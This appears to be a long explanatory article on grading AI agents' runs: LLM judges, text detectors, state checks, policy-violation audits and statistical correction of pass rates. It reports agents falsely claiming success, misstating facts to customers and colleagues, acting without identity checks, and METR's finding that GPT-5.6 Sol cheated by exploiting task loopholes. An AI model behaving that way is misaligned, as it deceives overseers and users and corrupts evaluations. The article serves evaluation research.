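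Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence that the work is done. The judges did rate failed runs that ended with a claim of success as much less suspicious than those that ended with an apology or a transfer. But deleting the agent's messages, which should have helped a great deal if confident language were the main problem, raised three judges' scores by between 0.03 and 0.07 and lowered the other two. With about 200 runs, differences of that size could be chance. The judges also seem to have had trouble with the tool calls. Wrong labels may also have lowered the scores, because a good judge would not rate a correct run as suspicious when the benchmark had wrongly marked it as failed.

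The AppWorld results are much weaker evidence against the judges, although the best score, 0.537, was equally poor. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then scored them on separating false successes from honest failures. All 200 runs had failed, so a judge that correctly and confidently answered "no" every time would have scored 0.5.

A separate test on the original τ-bench supports the finding for customer service. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, gave a judge built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded. The judge called 99% of them failures, so it was right about 90% of the time without distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Ranking the runs by its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.433. None of the judges in these two studies is among the strongest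 models of 2026, so we don't know how much better a current one would do.

### Detectors that count words

Much simpler programs did better in Advani's test. One detector counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives rarer ones more weight, and learns from labelled examples which are associated with false success. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, and it took about a millisecond per run. A trained neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

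The detector may just be recognizing the phrases used to label the data. Every false success contains a phrase such as "has been" or "successfully", because the program used those phrases to find it, and they are among the detector's strongest clues. Removing the 30 strongest clues lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and hiding the final message lowered it by 0.01. These checks are some evidence against the concern, but in the first one, and apparently in the second, runs of the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, so the detector could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

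The detector also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. It scored between 0.65 and 0.71 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. On AppWorld, a detector that read the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95, but it only separated false successes from failures the agent reported, which a developer could do perfectly by checking whether the agent had recorded "success" or "fail".

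Advani also reports that the word detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. The comparison is unfair to the judge, because the recall and precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its runs but about 7% of the detector's. With a 45% share, a method that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, and the detector still scores higher, at 0.83 to the judge's 0.64, though the gap is smaller than "four to eight times" suggests.

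A text detector's performance can also depend on which model plays the customer. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far a run's text lay from that of successful runs. This measure had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did. A detector tuned on simulated conversations may therefore not work on messages from real people.

The same paper describes a detector that reads the agent model's internal activity instead of its text, and its score held up when the simulated customer changed. But with a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, only 25% of the runs it flagged had failed when the overall failure rate was 5%, and only 6% when the rate was 1%. The researchers recommend using such detectors to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace that review.

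### Giving the judge something to compare the message with

A judge can do better if it receives direct evidence of the result. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A separate judge that looked at the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These figures don't show how often the judge rejects true claims, which a developer would also need to know.

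Smyth and colleagues used a program to list the files the agent had opened. Their judge compared that list with the agent's report and never saw the trajectory. The refund desk could likewise attach a short record to the final message, giving the sum paid and whether the eligibility check ran. Dana's correct refund and the one without the check would then look different to the judge, so its paired discrimination would no longer have to be zero.

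## Judging the end state and the whole trajectory

A state check compares the shop's data with what the data should be, so a confident closing message can't change the result. It would catch two of the six faults that Mohammadi planted at the refund desk: paying the wrong sum, and stopping before paying or escalating. A judge that reads only the agent's reply can't tell a wrong payment from a correct one if the reply still names the authorised sum.

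The other four, such as skipping the eligibility check on an order that happens to qualify, leave the data correct. A grader can catch these only by examining how the agent reached the end state and what it told the customer.

### Broken rules in successful τ-bench runs

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents pass τ-bench while breaking rules. They ran three models four times on the airline and retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, and assessed the runs on four axes:

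- **Utility:** whether τ-bench counts the run as a success.
- **Efficiency:** how much time, text and how many tool calls the agent used, and whether any calls were redundant.
- **Interaction quality:** whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, answered direct questions, stayed polite and protected personal data.
- **Procedural integrity:** whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, told the truth about its own actions, and reported data as the tools had returned it.

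They then counted the successes again under a stricter rule:

strict success = τ-bench success × c₁ × c₂ × … × c₆

Each c is 1 if the agent passed that check and 0 if it didn't. Four of the checks make up procedural integrity, and the other two are whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered direct questions. GPT-5 judged each check after reading the policy, the task's expected answer and the full transcript.

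| Agent | Domain | τ-bench success | Strict success | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail by τ-bench's count but loses to it under the stricter rule. The stricter rule also lowers scores on repeated trials. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of retail tasks but did so without a violation on only 24%, the best strict result of any model in either domain.

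The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on 124, which is good evidence that most of the flags are right. However, four of the Mistral runs include a broken promise that wasn't the agent's fault, because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act. The researchers read only flagged runs, so their review can't show how many violations the judge missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which was both the judge and the agent with the fewest flags, because a judge that tends to overlook its own model's mistakes would produce the same pattern.

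### How serious the violations were

The strict rule fails a run for any violation, and some violations would clearly have hurt someone. One customer, Mei Brown, falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the run passed. A colleague who trusted the summary could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

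Another customer, Aarav Garcia, wanted to move a trip to the following day. The booking tool listed his connecting flight's departure as 23:00, but the agent told him 5:00 pm. When the tool rejected his requested payment method, the agent put his $2,580 refund on a gift card without asking him. The agent had booked the right flights and used the gift card that the annotator expected, so this run also passed.

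Other violations are much milder. Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, leaving out an exception for cabin upgrades. The omission is misleading if the customer wants an upgrade and harmless otherwise. Cao and colleagues sort the 131 cases by type but not by severity, and they acknowledge that their rule treats all violations as equally disqualifying. The range of 27% to 78% is therefore a fair estimate of how often these agents broke some rule in a run that passed, but a poor estimate of how often they harmed a customer.

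Severity matters even more when interpreting a second result, from *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). The paper's tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules and then to check each run for breaches. For one airline run, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order and combination of its steps. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect τ²-bench reward, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

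AgentPex counted 723 violations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including those in failed runs. In most of them (449), the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids. This could do harm if an agent announced a result before the tool had returned it. In one run, however, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and the agent said it would go ahead and cancelled them in the same step, which gave the customer what she had asked for.

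This one habit may explain nearly all of the 48. The paper seems to say that it occurred in 128 of the 140 Claude runs. If so, only 12 runs were free of it, and ten of those must be the perfect-reward runs that had no violation. That leaves at most two of the 48 without the habit, so at least 46 had it. Some of those runs may also have contained something worse, but the 83% figure doesn't show how many.

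The habit also varied widely between models. AgentPex found it 29 times in GPT-4.1's runs and never in o4-mini's. But o4-mini was the only model that changed customers' accounts without first verifying who they were, which it did seven times. Its overall compliance score was still higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (62.9 against 57.6 out of 100), so a developer choosing between them on that score would have picked the agent with the security problem.

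The counts are uncertain. The language model can extract the same instruction twice, once as a rule about messages and once as a rule about steps, and AgentPex then penalises one mistake twice. Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 of its flags and found no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Those flags concerned the rules about messages, while the ban on writing and calling a tool together appears among the rules about steps.

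AgentPex can't replace the state check either. When the researchers used its score for the message rules to predict which runs had failed τ²-bench, a cutoff of 65 points caught only 48% of the failures. A wrong database entry is often hard to recognise from the conversation.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Reading the runs can change a result far more than it did in these customer service tests. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks with no simulated user. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The main result is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

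METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to get a passing result. R&D World reports three estimates, which differ only in how METR treats the runs in which it detected cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
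| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |

A grader that checked only whether the final result passed would have produced the largest of the three figures, which is far outside the range where METR trusts its suite. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

None of the treatments solves the problem. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Leaving these runs out avoids this but removes most of the evidence on some of the longest tasks, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. Any cheating that METR failed to notice counts as success in all three estimates. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to review and approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information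 for the evaluation.

The developer faces the same choice at the refund desk if the agent skips the eligibility check but pays Dana the right sum. The developer has to count the run as a failure, a success or no evidence. Reading the trajectory reveals the skipped check, but the pass rate still depends on how the developer counts the run.

### How well language models find the faulty step

People can't read every run in a large test suite, so developers use language models to judge them. Mohammadi's step-checking judge was very good at catching planted faults but missed more than half of the faults a real agent made. Other researchers have tested such judges on more varied material.

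*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a correct run on purpose, as Mohammadi did. They include changing an argument in a tool call, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, deleting a step, and repeating steps to make the record longer but no better. The judge compares the original with the damaged version in both orders and should choose the original each time, and if it chooses a version padded with repeated steps, it is rewarding length.

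KC reports results only for written answers in four languages, not for agent runs, so we don't know how often judges fail these nine tests. The task is also easier than real grading, because a judge that can pick the better of two records may still miss the fault when it sees only the faulty one.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, took runs by real agents on τ-bench's retail tasks and on a set of data analysis tasks. Three open judges went through the runs step by step. At each step they had only the record up to that point, and they wrote a short criticism if they found an error. Experienced data scientists then graded 1,131 of these criticisms:

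| Judge | Right step and right explanation | Right step, poor explanation | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 35% | 24% | 41% |

(These percentages come from the paper's counts. Its summary gives slightly higher figures for the best judge, about 88% for finding the right step and 65% for explaining it.)

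More reasoning clearly helped. The same model wrongly flagged 41% of the time with low effort and 16% with high effort. But about a quarter of each judge's flags pointed to the right step and gave a poor reason. Such a flag is enough to fail a faulty run, though a developer who used the explanation to repair the agent might fix the wrong thing.

The percentages favour cautious judges, because the graders checked only the steps that a judge had flagged. Qwen3-235B has the best percentage in the table, but it correctly identified 216 faulty steps, while GPT-OSS-120B with high effort identified 362. Both judged the same runs, so Qwen3-235B missed at least 146 faulty steps that the other judge found. The number of faulty steps that all three judges missed is unknown.

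To measure missed errors, people have to label every step, including those that no judge objected to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OSWorld-Pro* for 305 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. They divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people mark which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the same steps independently. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers and is 100 for perfect agreement.

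| What the judge had to decide | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step serves | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is possible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished work but much worse at recognising impossible work. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. A judge that called everything possible would score about 46 on that question, so 61.9 is a weak result. More reasoning made the judge slightly worse, because it became even less likely to call a subgoal impossible.

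This weakness would matter at a refund desk whenever a tool breaks. If the eligibility check is down all day, the agent should stop trying and escalate. A judge that wrongly believes the check was still possible could blame the agent for giving up. Wang and colleagues suspect the question is partly subjective, because a menu option may look missing until somebody opens the right submenu. People also agreed with one another somewhat less on this question than on the others, but far more than the judge agreed with them.

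### Judges that can inspect the environment

As well as reading the written record, a judge can query the database, open the files or search the web to check what the agent did. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 runs from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they restored the environment to the state the agent left it in and gave the judge tools to inspect it.

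In the main comparison, access to the environment raised the scores of both models that received it, GPT-5 mini's from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The improvement was largest on presentation slides, where the judge can open the file and look at the result. More rounds of inspection helped further, but more reasoning didn't reliably help.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine a judge's precision P and recall R, here in recognising success:

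F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a set with equal numbers of successful and failed runs, a judge that approves every run has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on this scale. Shi and colleagues describe their file and database runs as balanced. GPT-5 mini with tools scored between 67 and 68 on those runs, about the same as if it had approved all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 73. Inspection improves these judges, but a developer couldn't safely leave the verdict to either of them.

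The paper also claims that judges with tools beat the strongest judges without them, but only one of the two judges with tools did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, more than GPT-5 mini scored with tools. The gains from a stronger model and better evidence may well add up, but for budget reasons the main comparison gave tools to only two models, not including Gemini 3 Pro.

For a refund desk, such a judge could do part of a state check's work after launch, when no expected data exists, by looking up whether the shop paid Dana $54. It would still need the trajectory or a log of the tool calls to determine whether the agent had checked eligibility first.

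### Valid routes that a strict grader rejects

A serious objection to grading an agent's steps is that most tasks allow more than one good route. When Mohammadi let a real agent work at the refund desk, a rule that required the steps in a fixed order flagged 27 of the 47 acceptable runs. An agent might, for instance, read the return policy before looking up the order and still reach the right decision on the right evidence.

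A false-alarm rate of 27 in 47, or 57%, would make the rule useless in practice. Suppose that 5% of runs are faulty and the rule catches every one of them. The share of its flags that are right would be

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.57) = 0.08

so more than nine flags in ten would be false. The rate comes from one small model at one desk, but even a quarter of it would leave most flags wrong.

Language models can make the same mistake when they write the expected steps. In the run with the two duplicate bookings, AgentPex's model wrote a plan in which the agent looks up the customer's reservations again after cancelling, and AgentPex penalised the agent for not doing so. The agent had no way of knowing about this requirement, which came from the model's own plan, although a second lookup is sensible because a tool can fail without an error message. The judges in *Counsel* were told to flag any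 inefficient or unnecessary step, which also treats a detour as an error.

State checks can also give the wrong result. In one of the airline tasks that Cao and colleagues examined, the simulated user, Sophia Taylor, wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel. The agent refused, offered her a new booking on the date she wanted, and gave the price. She accepted but included the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and it passed. If it had made the booking, it would have failed. Nobody had thought of this outcome, and the annotator had expected the database to stay unchanged, even though the policy allows new bookings.

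The best reply to the objection is to enforce only what the policy requires and leave everything else to the agent. At the refund desk, a short program could go through the tool calls and require three things of every payment:

1. The agent ran an eligibility check on the same order beforehand.
2. That check approved the refund.
3. The sum paid is the sum that the check authorised.

An agent that looks up the order twice or reads the policy early would pass. An agent that skips the check would fail, even on Dana's order, where the money went to the right person. An agent that checks one order and pays for another would also fail.

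This works well for rules about money and permission, but a written policy can also contain rules that hardly matter. τ²-bench's airline policy bans the agent from writing to the customer while calling a tool, and enforcing that ban would fail most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs. The airline agent must also use a calculator tool, and AgentPex flagged a run in which the agent correctly added $248 and $259 without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers write instructions that separate mandatory rules from advice. Until they do, somebody has to decide which breaches fail a run and which ones the test merely counts. Deciding this before the test is safer, because a choice made afterwards could favour the agent the developer already prefers.

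A list of required steps also can't catch false statements. Garcia's agent told him the wrong departure time and then booked the right flights. A language model can check such a message against the tool results, or a program can if the message contains little more than prices and times.

For tasks that have no written policy, *OSWorld-Pro* compromises by grading whether the agent reached each subgoal and letting it choose the steps in between. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones, so a fixed sequence is reasonable. When a customer wants a refund and a change of address, the order doesn't matter to them, and a grader that required one would repeat the mistake of the fixed-order rule.

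### What each grader costs

These methods differ more in the human time they need than in the computing they need. The figures below come from different tasks and models, so they give only orders of magnitude.

| Grader | Cost or time per run | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge (Mohammadi) | 3.5 seconds on a small local model | A prompt |
| State check | Almost nothing | Somebody writes the correct final data for every scenario |
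| Program that checks required steps | Almost nothing | Somebody turns the policy's main rules into code |
| Step-checking judge (Mohammadi) | 10.4 seconds on a small local model | A prompt and the policy |
| AgentPex | $0.019 and 139 seconds, with about nine model calls | A model extracts the rules once per policy |
| Judge that reads screenshots (*OSWorld-Pro*) | $0.05 to $0.82, depending on the model | Somebody checks the subgoals for every task |
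| Person who reviews a judge's flags (*Counsel*) | 20 to 30 minutes | Training |
| Person who labels every step (*OSWorld-Pro*) | 5 to 20 hours | Training |

The fee for a language model is no longer a good reason to grade only the final message, because AgentPex could review 1,000 customer service runs for about $19. A person who spent 20 minutes on each would need 333 hours.

It makes sense to apply the cheap automated checks to every run and have people review only the runs still in doubt. A check of the end state and a program that looks for the required steps can fail many bad runs at once. A language model then reads the runs that passed, and people review the ones it flags. For GPT-5's airline runs in the study by Cao and colleagues, people would have reviewed 32 of the 120 successes, which would take about 11 hours at 20 minutes each.

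People should also read a random sample of the runs that the judge did not flag, a step most of these studies left out. If they read 59 such runs and find no serious fault, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the unflagged runs contain one. This takes at least 20 hours, and probably more, because finding an unmarked fault takes longer than confirming a marked one.

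## How the three faults combine in one pass rate

The suite, the simulated user and the judge can all inflate the same pass rate, and their effects don't simply add up. For each category i, let vᵢ be its share of the suite and qᵢ the agent's true success rate there with the simulated user. Let a be the share of good runs that the judge passes, and b the share of bad runs that it passes. Then

reported rate = v₁[a·q₁ + b·(1 − q₁)] + … + vₘ[a·qₘ + b·(1 − qₘ)]

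An easy suite puts too much weight on the categories the agent handles well, an over-helpful simulated user raises the success rates, and a lenient judge has a high b. The same formula gives the agent's true success rate in service if it uses shares of real traffic instead of suite shares, success rates with people instead of simulated users, and a judge with a = 1 and b = 0.

### An invented refund desk

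All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Success with people | Success with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Requests the agent must refuse | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Refunds during a tool failure | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| All traffic | 100% | 78% | 85.5% |

The suite contains only ordinary refunds. The judge passes 98% of good runs and 60% of bad ones, so the reported rate is

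0.98 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.961

The developer reports a 96.1% pass rate for an agent that succeeds with 78% of real customers. The next table shows the pass rate the developer would report after each possible set of repairs. A repaired suite matches real traffic, the agent succeeds as often with repaired simulated users as with people, and a repaired judge makes no mistakes.

| Repaired | Reported rate |
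|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.1% |
| Judge | 95.0% |
| Users | 94.2% |
| Suite | 92.5% |
| Users and judge | 90.0% |
| Suite and users | 89.6% |
| Suite and judge | 85.5% |
| All three | 78.0% |

Repairing each fault alone lowers the pass rate by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.6 points. These add up to about 6.6 points, but the gap is 18.1 points.

The easy suite hides most of the judge's leniency. Only 5% of its runs are bad, so the judge wrongly passes just 3 runs in 100. It also wrongly fails about 2 good runs, which cancels most of the error in the pass rate. With a representative suite and faithful simulated users, 22% of runs are bad. The judge then wrongly passes 13 runs in 100, and repairing the judge lowers the reported pass rate by 11.6 points.

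The lenient judge also makes the other two faults look smaller. When the true success rate in the test falls by one point, the reported rate falls by only a − b, or 0.38 points. Replacing over-helpful simulated users with faithful ones lowers true success on ordinary refunds by 5 points, but the reported rate drops by only 1.9. Differences between agents shrink by the same factor, so an agent that is ten points better looks only 3.8 points better.

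### A judge that looks accurate on easy cases

Suppose the developer checks the judge by having people grade the same runs. On the easy suite, the judge agrees with them on 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 95.1%, of runs. Under real conditions, the same judge agrees with them on only 85.2%. A program that passed every run would agree with them on 95.0% of the easy suite, so the judge's 95.1% there is little reassurance.

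*AgentLTL* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts on whether an agent's tool results supported its answer with those of a program that checks the record. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the program found support in only 20.9% of the runs, so a judge that always returned "no" would have agreed with it more often, on 79.1%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on good runs and its accuracy on bad runs. For the invented judge, this average, called balanced accuracy, is (0.98 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.69, whichever suite the developer uses. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

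The advantage of balanced accuracy over plain accuracy is harder to see in data from real agents. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents. Judges with higher balanced accuracy tended to estimate success rates with less error (a correlation of −0.79), but the correlation for plain accuracy was almost as strong (−0.77). This is as expected, because 53% of the runs had succeeded and the two measures are nearly the same when successes and failures are about equally common.

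The best judge in that study was right 90.9% of the time, which implies an a − b of roughly 0.8. No judge setup that Advani tested on τ²-bench exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, which corresponds to an a − b of 0.30 for a judge that answers only yes or no. The invented 0.38 is therefore within the range of real judges.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows a and b can correct the pass rate without replacing the judge. The judge passes a share a·q + b·(1 − q) of all runs, and solving for q gives

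q = (observed − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). At the refund desk with a repaired suite and faithful users, the judge passes 89.6% of runs, and (0.896 − 0.60) / 0.38 gives the true success rate of 78%. The formula corrects only the judge's mistakes, so applying it to the original 96.1% gives 95%, which is the agent's success rate with the simulated user on ordinary refunds.

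*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges. It shows that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below b / (b + 1 − a) and too low when it is above. At the refund desk the threshold is 96.8%, so this judge's raw score is too high for almost any agent. The paper also tests the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The correction reduced the error for all six models tested. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

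The formula fails when a equals b, because the judge then passes the same share of runs whatever the agent does. This happens with a reply-only judge when the agent's faults never show in its message. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports another case, in a drinks-ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220, the language model behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. It passed good and bad conversations alike, so no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

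The correction is also unreliable when a or b is estimated from few labels. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error is that large mostly because the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were impossible values below zero, and one of the judge's error rates there came from three labels.

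A weak judge may not be worth correcting. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad runs at the refund desk to estimate a and b, and the judge then grades 1,000 new runs. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected 78% has a margin of about 9 points either way. If people instead labelled 200 random runs and the developer ignored the judge, the margin would be about 6 points. Lee and colleagues find that a judge equally good at recognising good and bad runs must be right more than about 85% of the time before correcting it can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

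### When the judge's error rates change

Measuring a and b once and reusing them in the correction for every later version of the agent would save work, but it is risky because a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents, which recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The cases missing from an easy suite often involve longer runs, so error rates measured on Dana's refund may not hold for them.

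The formula also magnifies such changes. Suppose the invented judge passes 90% of bad runs during tool failures and 60% elsewhere, but the developer assumes 60% in both cases. The observed rate rises by 2.1 points, from 89.6% to 91.7%, while the corrected rate rises by 2.1 / 0.38, or 5.5 points, to 83.5%.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions and found that correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li treated the software tests' results as the truth, and no human has yet reviewed the code independently.

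One of Li's τ-bench results is harder to interpret. A judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that τ-bench's reward ignores. If the habit broke the airline's policy, the judge's ranking may have been the better one.

Reused error rates can also reverse a comparison between models that answer exam questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 points better, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. For one of the models, a − b was only 0.09.

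A random audit doesn't need constant error rates. People grade a random sample of the runs that the judge has just graded, and the developer calculates

estimate = judge's pass rate on all runs + average of (person's verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. At the repaired refund desk, the second term would average −11.6 points, which turns 89.6% into 78%. In a partly synthetic test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found errors of up to 24.5 points when they corrected every agent with the same a and b, and they never got the full ranking right in 250 attempts. More refined versions of the random audit kept the average error below 0.3 points.

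The audit saves few human labels when the judge is weak. With 200 of 1,000 runs audited, the margin at the refund desk would be about 5 points, slightly better than the 6 points from the human labels alone. Li also found that adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for a comparison by only 5% when people had labelled 80 tasks.

### What developers should report with a pass rate

A reader can't tell from "96.1%" whether the agent is good or the test is easy. Developers should therefore also publish:

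- The number of scenarios and the pass rate in each category, with its share of real traffic if they know it. The list should include categories they know about but haven't tested.
- The model that played the user, its instructions, how often it broke its brief, and the agent's success with people on a sample of the same tasks.
- What the judge could see, the values of a and b, how many good and bad runs each value rests on, and which agent produced those runs.
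- The raw and corrected pass rates, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in a and b. Fiedler asks for this and recommends a weaker claim when a − b is small.
- The share of planned runs that received a valid grade, which *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) calls scored coverage. Leaving out runs that crashed can raise the pass rate.
- Separate rates for completing the task and for completing it within the policy, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends.
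- The trajectories and the changes to the data, so that others can grade the runs again. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends releasing them with the scores.

From the first and third items alone, a reader would learn that the invented desk's suite has no refusals or tool failures and that its judge passes 60% of bad runs. The reader could then work out that the agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary refunds with a simulated customer, and that nobody has tested the other 30% of traffic.

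### Which fault to repair first

A developer who tried each repair separately would repair the judge last, because repairing it alone lowers the rate by only 1.1 points. But once the suite is representative, repairing the judge lowers the rate by 7.0 points, while repairing the users instead lowers it by 2.9. In this example, it is therefore better to repair the suite first, then the judge, then the users, which takes the reported rate from 96.1% to 92.5%, then 85.5%, then 78%.

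This order is also practical. Measuring b requires bad runs, and at a 5% failure rate the developer would need about 2,000 runs to collect 100 bad ones. With the representative suite, about 690 runs would be enough. Once the judge is accurate, the developer can see the full effect of changing the simulated user. Checking the simulated user against people is probably the most expensive step, and it is easier to plan once the developer knows which categories matter.

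The best order of repairs may change with other numbers. If the judge passed only 10% of bad runs, the pass rate after repairing the suite would be 85.2%, almost the same as with a perfect judge, so the developer should repair the simulated users next. In either case, the score falls after each repair although the agent hasn't changed, so the developer should rerun the previous version of the agent on the repaired test before comparing it with a new version.
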